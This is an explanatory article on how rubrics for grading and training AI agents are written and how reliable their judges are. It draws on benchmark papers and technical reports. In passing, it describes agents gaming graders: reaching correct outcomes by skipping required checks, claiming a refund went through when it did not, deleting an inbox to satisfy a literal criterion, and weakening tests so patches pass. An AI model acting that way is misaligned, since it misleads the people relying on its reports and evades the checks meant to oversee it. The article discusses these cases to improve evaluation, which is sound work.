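# Rubrics for agentic tasks: how they are written and how reliable they are for evaluation and training

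## What a task rubric for an agent contains

A task rubric for an AI agent is a list of criteria for grading attempts at one task. The agent is a language model that works through the task in many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Benchmark designers use rubrics to score agents. Developers use them to decide which recorded attempts are good enough to train a new model on, and to set the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

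The main alternative to a rubric is an outcome-only check, which tests the final result and not how the agent reached it. For a flight booking, a short program can look for the reservation in the airline's database. This check is easy to run, and its result is hard to dispute. But an agent that almost finished gets the same zero as one that never started, and an agent that booked the flight but broke the airline's rules gets full marks. A rubric can give these attempts different scores, though how meaningful the differences are depends on how well the criteria are written and how reliably the grader applies them.

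### Trajectories, outcomes and judges

The trajectory is the full record of one attempt: messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends, plus any files the agent hands over. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

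Code can grade some criteria, such as whether a refund amount is correct. It gives the same result every time, but it tends to reject correct work in a form the code's author didn't foresee. Anthropic describes a benchmark grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and several other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive setup.

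For a criterion like "the agent explained the resolution clearly", designers usually use a judge, a language model that decides whether an attempt meets a criterion. Judges can handle varied answers, but the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Anthropic advises calibrating judges against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide.

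The verifier is the whole grading system, which consists of the judge, the evidence it receives and the rules that combine its verdicts. A judge can only assess what it sees, and verifiers differ a lot in what they let it see. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tests agents on 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Its judge runs once for each criterion, and each time it receives the agent's complete action history and the screenshots from the attempt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge with tools for opening the files an agent produced and checking the calculations in them.

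### The three parts, as Kimi K2's developers used them

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The accompanying report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the company generated practice tasks to teach the model to use tools. Each task came with a rubric in three parts:

- Success criteria state the results that the task requires.
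- Expected tool-use patterns state which tools the agent should call, and sometimes with what arguments or in what order.
- Checkpoints give credit for reaching a stated intermediate result.

For a request to move Thursday's meeting to a time that suits everyone, a success criterion might be that the calendar now shows the meeting in a slot when all attendees are free. An expected tool-use pattern might be that the agent queries the attendees' calendars before it edits the event, and a checkpoint might be that it has found at least one workable slot. An agent that finds a slot and then doesn't save the change would pass the checkpoint but fail the success criterion.

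To build the pipeline around these rubrics, the team first collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all built on the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. They then generated over 20,000 synthetic tools. They split broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into narrower domains and produced tools for each domain, with an interface and a description of what each tool does. They made thousands of distinct agents by pairing different system prompts (standing instructions to a model) with different sets of tools. Kimi's shorter public announcement of the model puts the number at hundreds.

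For each agent, the team generated tasks ranging from simple to complex, and a rubric for each task. The agents then attempted the tasks in a simulated world. Language models played the users, with different personalities and ways of talking. A tool simulator answered the agents' calls and tracked state, so changes an agent made early on persisted. The simulator also added controlled randomness, so some calls failed or only partly worked.

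Finally, a judge compared each trajectory with the task's rubric, and the pipeline kept only those that met the success criteria. Training the model to imitate only the successful attempts is a form of rejection sampling. The pipeline produced tens of thousands of training examples. Because simulation can be wrong about how real software behaves, the team added real execution environments, mainly for coding, where test suites can check whether the code works.

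The report omits much of what a reader would need to assess the filter. It includes no example of a tool-use rubric; the rubrics in an appendix are for grading chat responses, with rules such as not opening with praise for the user's question. It also doesn't name the judge model, give the judge's agreement with human graders, or state what share of trajectories passed the filter. The Kimi Team credit the data with significant improvements in tool use, and Kimi K2 did score well on tool-use benchmarks for its time, but those scores reflect all of the model's training.

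It is also unclear how much two of the rubric's three parts affected which trajectories were kept. The judge evaluated trajectories against the whole rubric, but the stated condition for keeping one was that it met the success criteria, and the team say they wanted to allow natural variation in how agents completed tasks. The tool-use patterns may have counted towards success, or an agent may have been able to ignore the expected tools entirely and still end up in the training data. The difference matters more if the model that wrote the rubrics favoured its own usual way of solving a task.

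People can check a judge like this on a sample. *AgentSynth* (2025), a pipeline that generates computer-use tasks, compared its automated verifier's pass-or-fail verdicts with human judgment on 100 random instances, and the two matched in more than 85% of them. The sample is small, but it gives some idea of the error rate.

### Rubrics from other pipelines

Later developers have kept the same basic design. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic tasks with explicit success criteria and expected tool-use patterns, in almost the same words as Kimi K2's. Some pipelines specify the agent's steps much more tightly. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a different model family from Kimi K2 despite the name, each workplace task in one of the datasets has an answer key that lists the required tool calls, their arguments and the expected outputs.

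Kimi K2's pipeline was itself inspired by *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests tool use in settings that include multi-turn conversations. ACEBench scores the result and the process separately, as *FAMA* (2026) explains. End-to-end accuracy is 1 if every attribute of the final state matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Process accuracy is *n*/*m*, where *m* is the number of calls in an ideal sequence and *n* is the number of steps at which the agent's calls match it. This is a process score, meaning a score for how the agent carried out the steps, whether or not it reached the goal. An agent that matches four of five ideal calls scores 0.8, even if it left out the fifth because it found a shorter route.

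*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar pipeline with simulated users and tools, prints a complete rubric. The task is to create a weekly newsletter for an elderly resident. The rubric forbids one behaviour, using the VoiceTranscriber tool on recordings longer than 90 seconds. Transcribing without first confirming the length also counts as a violation. The rubric lists seven sub-goals, five of which name a particular tool, such as retrieving a quote with LiteratureFinder. It also lists five things the agent must ask or confirm with the user before it acts, including whether the user wants audio narration.

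One sub-goal in this otherwise careful example is to generate the audio narration, with no exception for a user who doesn't want it. An agent that asks, is told no and sensibly skips the narration would lose credit. Lyu and colleagues drew their sub-goals from attempts by a strong model. This bases the rubric on things an agent has really done, but it can also require every agent to take a step that was optional.

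### From verdicts to a score

Most rubrics combine their verdicts with a weighted sum. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the standard form. Let *v* be 1 if the attempt meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the criterion's weight, with all weights at least zero and adding up to 1. Then:

weighted score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning and normalised the total so that a task with twenty criteria doesn't give a larger reward than a task with five. Some verifiers also subtract points for bad behaviour. The filter in *GraphForge* (2026) gives fractional credit for partly met requirements, deducts a penalty for each violation, and divides the result by the total positive weight. An attempt with enough violations can score below zero.

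Partial credit changes how far apart agents look. Jang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion on 55.4% of tasks and had a rubric score of 81.8 out of 100. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B met every criterion on 7.6% of tasks and scored 42.5. With the same criteria and judge, Opus looks about seven times as good on the first measure and about twice as good on the second. The share of perfect runs is probably more useful to someone who wants to delegate a task without checking the result. Partial scores are more useful to a developer checking whether a weak model is improving, since nearly all its runs miss at least one criterion.

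A weighted sum lets an agent make up for a serious violation with good work elsewhere. Gates prevent this. A gate is a condition that sets the whole score to zero when the agent violates it:

gated score = *g* × (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ), where *g* is 0 if the agent violates any gate and 1 otherwise

The reward that Lyu and colleagues used in training is zero if the agent does anything forbidden. Otherwise, it is the average of the share of sub-goals completed and the share of required user interactions carried out. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, arranges its criteria in a tree and marks some as critical. If an attempt fails a critical item, the branch above it scores zero. Otherwise, the branch gets the average of its non-critical items. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has the strictest version, which multiplies all the verdicts together, so an attempt that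 fails any criterion gets no credit.

Gates increase the effect of grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails an agent on a criterion with a weight of 0.3, it loses 0.3, but if that criterion is a gate, the agent's whole score drops to zero. If a rubric has five gates and the judge wrongly reports a violation on each one 3% of the time, independently, about 14% of faultless attempts will score zero.

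### A refund, graded four ways

Anthropic's guide includes a sample task in which a support agent handles a refund. A simplified version shows what the different scores can and can't separate. Suppose company policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before it pays anything, and the rubric has these criteria:

- 0.5 for a correct refund record in the database
- 0.3 for a call to the tool verify_identity before the refund
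- 0.2 for an accurate closing message to the customer

In run A, the agent skips verification, issues the correct refund and tells the customer so. In run B, it verifies the customer and tries to issue the refund, but the payment system is down, and it truthfully reports that the refund has not gone through. In run C, it verifies the customer with a different tool that the policy also accepts, then issues the refund and reports it accurately. The outcome-only check looks for the correct refund record.

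| Run | Outcome-only check | Weighted rubric | Gate on verify_identity | Gate on any accepted identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no verification | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: payment outage, honest report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: verified with another valid tool | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The rubric is more informative about run B. The outcome-only check gives B the same zero as an agent that did nothing and told the customer the money was on its way. The rubric would also give that dishonest agent zero, but it gives B 0.5 for following the procedure and telling the truth. Anthropic recommends partial credit because a support agent that diagnoses the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

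The weighted rubric doesn't distinguish run A from run C. Run A is a corrupt success, an attempt that reaches the correct outcome by breaking a required procedure, and C did nothing wrong, but both score 0.7. Their individual verdicts are also identical, since both runs pass the first and last criteria and fail the middle one. Somebody has to read the trajectories to find the difference. Turning the verify_identity criterion into a gate makes things worse for C, which then scores zero because it followed the policy with a different tool from the one the criterion expects.

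The last column shows that the problem comes from the criterion's wording. If the criterion requires any accepted identity check before the refund, and also serves as the gate, C gets full marks and A gets none. This works only if the rubric's author knows which other methods the policy accepts, or if the judge can recognise them.

Anthropic's guide warns that checking for specific tool calls in a specific order is too brittle, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It says that grading what the agent produced is often better. Yet its sample refund task lists verify_identity as a required call. The guide presents the sample as an illustration of the available graders, but there is a decent reason to require the call, because the refund record looks the same whether or not the agent checked who was asking. If the support system logged every identity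 check, whichever tool the agent used, a grader could check the final state without requiring a particular tool. Otherwise, the only evidence is in the trajectory.

Choosing the weights also takes judgment. The weighted rubric ranks A, which paid out money without knowing who was asking, above B, which did everything right during an outage. A shop worried about fraud would want the opposite order, which a gate produces. A shop that refunds two-dollar items and cares mostly about speed might accept 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B.

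### Measuring how often a judge is right

All these scores depend on correct verdicts, and researchers test verdicts by comparing them with human ones. Suppose experts grade 100 attempts as pass or fail, a judge grades the same 100, and we treat the experts as correct:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass (60 attempts) | 54 | 6 |
| Experts fail (40 attempts) | 10 | 30 |

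The false positive rate is the share of attempts that actually failed but that the judge passes, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Researchers can compute it the same way for a single criterion.

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, 54 out of 64, or 0.84. Recall is the share of truly successful attempts that the judge passes, 54 out of 60, or 0.90. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.87. F1 can be misleadingly high for a lenient judge. A judge that passed all 100 attempts without reading them would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, with a false positive rate of 100%.

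Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. The judge and the experts agree on 84 of the 100 attempts. But the experts pass 60% and the judge passes 64%, so two graders handing out verdicts at random at those rates would agree on 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.528 of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, which is what the judge that passes everything would get.

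Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional projects, the evaluator and human experts agreed on 446 of 478 rubric decisions, or 93.3%. If both had passed half of the criteria, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.87. If both had passed 90% of them, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.63.

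For filtering training data, the judge's false positive rate is probably the first number to check, and it does more damage when tasks are harder. The judge in the example keeps 64 attempts, 10 of which (16%) are really failures. If the tasks were harder and only 20 of 100 attempts truly succeeded, a judge with the same error rates would keep 18 of the 20 successes and 20 of the 80 failures, so more than half of the training set would be failed attempts. The judge in *Kimi K2*'s pipeline may have been much better, but without its false positive rate and the share of attempts that truly succeeded, nobody outside the company can work out how many failures the model learned to imitate.

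## How success criteria, tool-use expectations and checkpoints are written

How consistently a judge grades depends partly on which model wrote the criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade each criterion five times. Its verdicts were mixed on 2 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 of 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. The samples are small, but the same judge graded both sets, so the wording of the criteria probably explains much of the gap.

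### Success criteria

A good success criterion is usually binary (either met or not met), atomic (it tests one thing) and evidence-based (it refers to something the judge can look up, such as a calendar entry or a spreadsheet cell).

For the request to move Thursday's meeting to a time that suits everyone, a careless author might write "The agent reschedules the meeting appropriately". Two careful graders could disagree about a slot at seven in the morning. A better version splits the criterion and points to the calendar:

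- The calendar shows the meeting on a weekday, between 09:00 and 17:00.
- Every attendee was free for the whole of the new slot before the agent moved the meeting.
- The old Thursday entry no longer exists.

The user never mentioned working hours, so the word "appropriately" left open whether an early slot counts as a failure. The author has to decide that when rewriting the criterion.

Even a criterion that names its evidence is impossible to grade if the judge can't open that evidence. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks by the kind of check each one needs. About 21% require the verifier to recompute a figure from its inputs, 16.5% concern fonts, layout and branding, and 9% involve tracing a value between two places, such as two sheets of a workbook. Six of the nine kinds of check depend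 on properties, such as spreadsheet formulas, that are lost when software converts a file to plain text or an image. An author who checks a formula by clicking on the cell may not realise that the judge will see only the number in it.

Rubric writers can also split criteria too finely, according to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). The paper's rule is "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting a criterion only into pieces that are still meaningful. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, and covers two sets of tasks. ComplexConstraints tests whether a model follows long, detailed instructions, and CoreCraft is a simulated company in which agents do office work.

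Suppose the correct answer to a question is that revenue fell 12% in 2025. A rubric author could split this into four criteria: the answer mentions revenue, mentions 2025, gives a percentage, and says that revenue fell 12%. A model that answers "revenue rose 30% in 2025" would meet three of the four and score 0.75, whereas it would score 0 if the only criterion were that the answer says revenue fell 12% in 2025. In reinforcement learning, the split version would reward the model for confidently giving wrong answers in the right format.

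Mehta and colleagues also warn against reading requests too literally. In their example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several models' responses, restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and base the criteria on that restatement. The same problem arises with agents, for example when someone asks one to clear their inbox before a holiday. An agent that deletes every message without reading it would get full marks on the criterion "the inbox contains no messages".

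Rubric authors then test each criterion by grading a reference response by hand and checking that the judge agrees. Next, they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion, that a poem should avoid alliteration, failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The author rewrote it to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge's verdicts were then correct for both versions of the response. For factual criteria, authors include the answer. They write "states that the closing price was $41.20" rather than "states the correct closing price", so that the judge can compare the response with the criterion without having to know the price.

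Some features are desirable without being compulsory. Mehta and colleagues divide criteria into required ones, bonus ones that can only add to the score, and penalty ones that can only subtract from it:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

The designer chooses the bonus weight α and the penalty weight β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, an agent that meets 8 of 10 required criteria, earns one of two bonuses and violates one of four penalty criteria gets 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The bonus cancels out the violation, so anything unacceptable still needs a gate.

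### How strictly to match tool calls

Expected tool-use patterns often come from a reference trajectory, one known way of solving the task. For the meeting, it might contain five calls:

1. get_event (Thursday's meeting)
2. get_calendar (Ana)
3. get_calendar (Ben)
4. update_event (Friday, 10:00)
5. send_message (both attendees)

Suppose an agent reads Ben's calendar before Ana's, checks that a room is free, and otherwise does the same. It has done nothing wrong, but its grade depends on the matching rule:

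- **Exact sequence.** The agent must make the same calls in the same order, with nothing extra. It fails because of both the swapped calendars and the room check.
- **Required calls in order.** The agent may make extra calls in between, so the room check no longer matters. It still fails, because Ben came before Ana.
- **Required calls in any order.** The agent passes.
- **Required and forbidden calls only.** The author lists a few calls that the agent must make, here update_event and send_message, and a few it must not make, such as delete_event. The rest is up to the agent, and it passes.

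Software for testing agents offers most of these options. Google's ADK, a toolkit for building agents, has EXACT, IN_ORDER and ANY_ORDER settings. The agent above would fail under EXACT, which is the default. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* can check ordered calls, unordered calls and disallowed tools, and it reports an all-or-nothing result and a percentage from the same evaluation.

Settings with similar names can follow different rules. ADK's ANY_ORDER setting allows extra calls, but the unordered mode in LangChain, another toolkit, is for the same calls in a different order. The room check would probably cause a failure there. LangChain also has a "superset" mode that allows extra calls and a "subset" mode for checking that an agent stays within its expected scope.

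Loosening the rule allows more unusual but valid routes to pass, but it also lets bad ones through. The table shows two more attempts at the same task. Run B moves the meeting and notifies everyone before reading the calendars. Run C replaces the two calendar calls with a single call to find_common_slot, which returns a time when both people are free.

| Rule | A: swapped calendars, extra room check | B: moves first, checks later | C: uses find_common_slot |
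|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | fail | fail | fail |
| Required calls in order | fail | fail | fail |
| Required calls in any order | pass | pass | fail |
| Required and forbidden calls only | pass | pass | pass |
| Any availability check for both people, before the change | pass | fail | pass |

Unlike the four standard rules, the rule in the last row distinguishes the careful run A from the reckless run B, because it fixes the order only where order matters and accepts any tool that supplies the information. Writing such a rule takes more work because the author has to know why the reference includes each step.

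Rubric authors must also decide how closely a call's arguments must match the reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, offers three main settings: all the arguments must be equal, the call must contain every argument in the reference but may add others, or only the tool's name must match. If Friday at 14:00 is also free, an exact match on the update_event call would fail an agent that chose it. Matching only the name would pass an agent that moved the meeting to 03:00. A sensible compromise is to put only the meeting's identifier in the reference and test the time with a success criterion.

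Flexible matching can cause a simple program to fail an agent that made the right calls. Suppose the reference requires one search for hotels in Paris and one for hotels in any city, and the agent searches Paris and then Rome. The program might pair the Paris search with "any city", find that Rome doesn't match "Paris", and fail the agent. *AuditKIT* avoids this by looking for the pairing that matches the most calls. It also lets an author list several valid routes. For each attempt, it picks one route and computes every reference score against it, so an agent can't get a good result by matching half of one solution and half of another.

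*M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, gives further reasons not to compare trajectories step by step. Agents often make several independent tool calls in one step and sometimes correct earlier mistakes. The benchmark therefore matches calls wherever they occur in the trajectory, so an agent that gets a call wrong and later repeats it correctly still earns credit.

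Even a perfect match with the expected tool calls is limited evidence because, as *AuditKIT* points out, a list of calls doesn't show that the agent used the results. An agent scheduling a meeting could read both calendars, ignore them and pick a slot at random. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tool use, reports final-answer accuracy alongside its trajectory scores, so readers can see when the two diverge.

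### Checkpoints and the order of steps

Checkpoints give agents credit for progress without prescribing every tool call. τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, checks only whether the final state of a database is correct, regardless of how the agent reached it. Lu and colleagues (2025) scored agents on reaching milestones and avoiding forbidden actions. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) built on both ideas to test agents on live software, where a fixed answer such as today's share price soon goes out of date.

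One pipeline starts with an agent that explores real tools and completes a task. A model then turns the successful trajectory into two kinds of checkpoints. The first requires the agent to call one of several interchangeable tools, sometimes with a condition on the arguments, and the second requires a particular value to appear in a tool's result. The order of two checkpoints matters only if one depends on the other. The specification can also include "minefields", which are effects the agent must not cause, such as deleting the wrong file. Hitting one fails the whole task.

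This is close to the last row of the meeting table, but it is less flexible in practice because only 15.5% of the tool-call checkpoints accept more than one tool. The benchmark also replays recorded tool results instead of calling the live software, so that every model faces the same conditions. If an agent makes a call that has no close match in the recording, it gets an error, so a new route to the right result fails even if it would have worked on the real system. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limitation to keep scores comparable, and their framework also has a live mode without it.

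A rubric can use checkpoints without giving partial credit for them. *DynamicMCPBench* counts a task as solved only if an agent satisfies the whole specification in three separate attempts. Across 24 models, the success rate was 39% on tasks that needed one or two dependent tool calls and 13% on those that needed five or more.

Anyone writing a rubric with partial credit has to decide how many times one mistake should count. Suppose the rubric for the meeting gives 0.2 for finding a slot when everyone is free, 0.5 for moving the meeting to such a slot, and 0.3 for telling the attendees. The agent misreads Ben's calendar, books a time when Ben is busy, and sends everyone an accurate message about it. If the last item is "tells the attendees the time now in the calendar", the agent scores 0.3. If it is "tells the attendees a time when all of them are free", the agent scores 0. Both wordings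 are defensible. The first measures whether the agent reports its actions accurately, while under the second the agent loses points on all three items for one misreading.

When a checkpoint describes a state, the rubric writer also has to decide when to check it. For example, an agent may save a draft email that the mail program deletes once the agent sends it. A grader that inspects only the final state won't find the draft, so it needs a log or a snapshot from when the draft existed. Writing the checkpoint as "The agent called save_draft" would avoid this problem, but the checkpoint would again depend on a particular tool.

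### Experts as authors

People with professional experience know requirements that task descriptions leave out. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on investment-banking work such as valuation models. Its contributing experts all had at least two years' experience in the field, and they had to pass an assessment and complete training in rubric writing before creating tasks. Their criteria cover technical correctness, whether a document is ready to show a client, and whether a colleague could audit it. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical).

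The benchmark's paper reports an average of 150 criteria per task. Dücker and colleagues sampled 24 of the 100 tasks in version 1.1 and counted between 67 and 128 criteria per task, with a median of 104, so a revision probably shortened the rubrics. The tasks take a banker five hours on average, which helps explain why the rubrics are so long. But long rubrics make perfect scores less likely. An agent with a 99% chance of meeting each of 104 criteria, independently, would meet all of them in about 35% of attempts.

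Mehta and colleagues use shorter rubrics, with 10 to 40 criteria for each ComplexConstraints prompt and a median of 19. One expert drafts the prompt and a reference response, which anchors the rubric. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The writers see how current models respond, so they can write criteria for mistakes that models actually make and adjust the difficulty until models succeed some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning the most signal. However, a rubric tuned to these mistakes may miss the ones that later models make.

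Experts can also supply general principles and leave the drafting to software, as they do in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) for financial research. Its pipeline turns analysts' past queries into task types, drafts criteria for each type and tags each criterion with the principles it applies. A reviewer then accepts, edits or deletes each draft. The result is 1,224 criteria for 200 tasks, an average of 6.1 each. That is a small fraction of *BankerToolBench*'s total, but these criteria are meant to cover a type of request, so they can't include the correct figures for a particular company.

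### Models as authors

A model can write a rubric from the task description alone. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) gives a model the instruction, the domain, the context and the expected tools. The model must identify what success requires, group it into about five separate dimensions, give each a weight, and describe five levels of performance, from 1 (broken) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (exemplary). For a task that chains several web services, the dimensions might include choosing the right service and recovering from errors. The system writes one rubric per type of task and reuses it.

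The judge scores every step of an attempt on every dimension, and also states how relevant the step is to that dimension, from 0 to 1. The system then averages the step scores, with more weight on later steps:

dimension score = sum of (step score × relevance × step weight) ÷ sum of step weights

As printed, this formula lowers an excellent attempt's score for steps that have little to do with the dimension, because a step with a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.2 contributes only 1 to the average. A version in the paper's appendix avoids this by dividing by total relevance, but it isn't clear which version produced the results.

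Ding compared the scores with experts' rankings of 300 pairs of attempts on each of three benchmarks. The correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was 0.79 on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and averaged 0.77 across the three benchmarks. For GPT-4 without a rubric, it was 0.64 on WebArena and 0.62 on average.

The advantage of the rubric itself is probably smaller than that. The best version of the system uses a filter that discards attempts with a low score on any one dimension, keeping only 61.5% of the pairs. The filter doesn't change the scores of the attempts it keeps, so the correlation may have risen because it covers an easier set. Without the filter, the paper's WebArena figures range from 0.71 to 0.76. GPT-4o reached 0.68 with a generic rubric and the same number of calls, so by these figures the task-specific rubric adds 0.03 to 0.08.

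Ding also used the scores to build pairs of better and worse attempts and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer the better ones. Its success rate on WebArena was 27.8%, compared with 21.0% when the pairs came from Prometheus, a judge model with fixed criteria. The gains on the other two benchmarks were 8.5 and 7.7 percentage points. These results also use the filter, which is a fair advantage here because the filter is meant to choose good training pairs.

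Five experts rated the rubrics on 60 tasks. On a five-point scale for completeness, they gave the generated rubrics 4.1, expert-designed rubrics 4.5 and a generic rubric 1.6. The generated rubrics sometimes lacked specialised items, such as how the agent should handle a CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests. These obstacles are hard for a model to predict from the task description alone.

Exploring the environment before writing a rubric can supply some of the missing information. For software repair, Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI gave a rubric generator up to 30 turns to search and read a project's code, without access to the hidden tests, the human fix or the version history. It then wrote criteria under four headings, with weights from 1 to 3. The headings cover whether a proposed patch (a set of code changes) is small and local, does what the bug report asks, avoids cheating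 (by weakening tests, for example), and should behave properly when the code runs. A judge applies the criteria to the patch without running it.

The team evaluated the rubrics by using them to choose between patches. A coding model produced 16 patches for each of 500 bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The verifier chose the highest-scoring patch for each bug, and hidden tests then checked whether it worked.

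| How the verifier chooses | Bugs fixed, patches by Qwen3-32B | Bugs fixed, patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| A judge's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written after exploring the code | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric did better than every other practical method, and for both coding models it achieved more than half of the possible improvement over choosing at random. In each case it still fell about 11 points short of the best possible result, because of bugs where at least one of the 16 patches worked but the one chosen using the rubric didn't.

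When the same generator wrote rubrics without access to the code, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. The uncertainty on the 54.2% figure is about 2.2 points, so the smaller drop could be noise. The choice of generator made a bigger difference. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, the success rate was about 54% with rubrics from the strongest models, 45% with rubrics from Qwen3-Coder itself, and 43% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, which is only slightly better than choosing at random. Changing the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort raised the success rate from 52.6% to 55.0%. In this experiment, a strong model that hadn't seen the code wrote more useful rubrics than a weak model that had, and upgrading the generator raised the success rate more than upgrading the judge.

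Criteria written with access to the code are more specific. Without access, one criterion required a change to whichever file generates the HTML for keyboard shortcuts. With access, the criterion named the class KeyboardTransform in transforms.py. A judge can check the second version quickly, but a programmer who fixes the bug somewhere else will fail it. A criterion for another bug restricted the changes to lines 1218–1230 of a file. Such over-specified criteria are a common defect in generated rubrics.

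Rubric writers can also draw on past attempts. The pipelines of Kamiński and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues draw checkpoints for a single task from attempts at that task. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) instead built one list of behaviours for four simulated environments, which include household chores, online shopping and database queries. They began with attempts by a small, partly trained model. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the behaviours in these attempts with about 1,150 different names, which the team merged into 59. Because the small model had mostly failed, the list covered mistakes well but successes poorly. Adding attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 helped fill the gaps and brought the total to 82.

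Many of the behaviours form contrasting pairs. If an agent can't take an apple because the fridge is closed, opening the fridge counts as `revises_plan_after_failure`, and trying to take the apple again counts as `repeats_failed_action`. To label a successful attempt, the judge starts from the step that achieved the goal, finds the nearest earlier step that made it possible, and repeats this back to the beginning, ignoring all other steps. For a failed attempt, it counts the mistakes and reports the two to four most frequent.

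The judge receives the attempt's reward before it starts judging, and if the attempt fully succeeded, it is instructed to report only good behaviours. It would therefore probably give no negative label to an agent that reached the goal by breaking a rule. This makes the list a poor tool for finding such corrupt successes, which are one of the main reasons to examine trajectories.

Wang and colleagues use the labels to choose which groups of attempts to train on and to give the model extra guidance during training, not as a reward. They argue that this makes an incomplete list less harmful, because a missing behaviour makes two attempts look more alike than they are, whereas a missing criterion in a reward can teach the model the wrong thing.

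With Qwen2.5-3B, the method's average success rate across three environments was 54.2%, against 48.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of attempts per update. With Qwen3-4B, the rates were 58.5% and 51.6%. The method beat the best alternative by only 1.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. When the team labelled the same attempts twice, 68.8% got an identical set of labels. The overall label profile of a large batch hardly changed, so the labels are reliable enough for choosing training data, but they would give a noisy score for a single attempt.

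### What each source costs

The costs fall at different points. Some sources are expensive when the author writes the rubric, and others when the judge applies it.

| Author | Information available | Size | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Task, source files, professional knowledge, sometimes model responses | 67–128 criteria per banking task; 10–40 per ComplexConstraints prompt | Time of trained experts and reviewers |
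| Model, from the task text | Instruction, domain, context, expected tools | About 5 dimensions per type of task | About 40 judge calls per WebArena attempt |
| Agent, after exploring the code | Bug report and code before the fix | 13–26 criteria per bug | $0.245 per rubric, then $0.003 per patch |
| Model, from past attempts | Failed and successful attempts, with rewards | 82 behaviours shared by all tasks | One judge call per attempt; with the extra guidance, training steps take 1.63 times as long |

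Writing a rubric for software repair costs $0.245, which is most of the $0.293 total if the rubric grades only 16 patches. If it grades 1,000 attempts during reinforcement learning, the grading costs $3 and the writing is a minor expense. At that volume, even an expert rubric that cost $500 to write would add only 50 cents per attempt. But each extra criterion gives the judge more to check on every attempt, so a developer who plans to train on a rubric has a reason to keep it short, whoever writes it.

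## Tests of a rubric before it is used

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still produce the wrong score if the criteria are wrong. Anthropic describes an example from a benchmark by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some tasks told agents to optimise something until it reached a stated threshold, but the grader only passed results that exceeded the threshold. Claude lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal got better scores.

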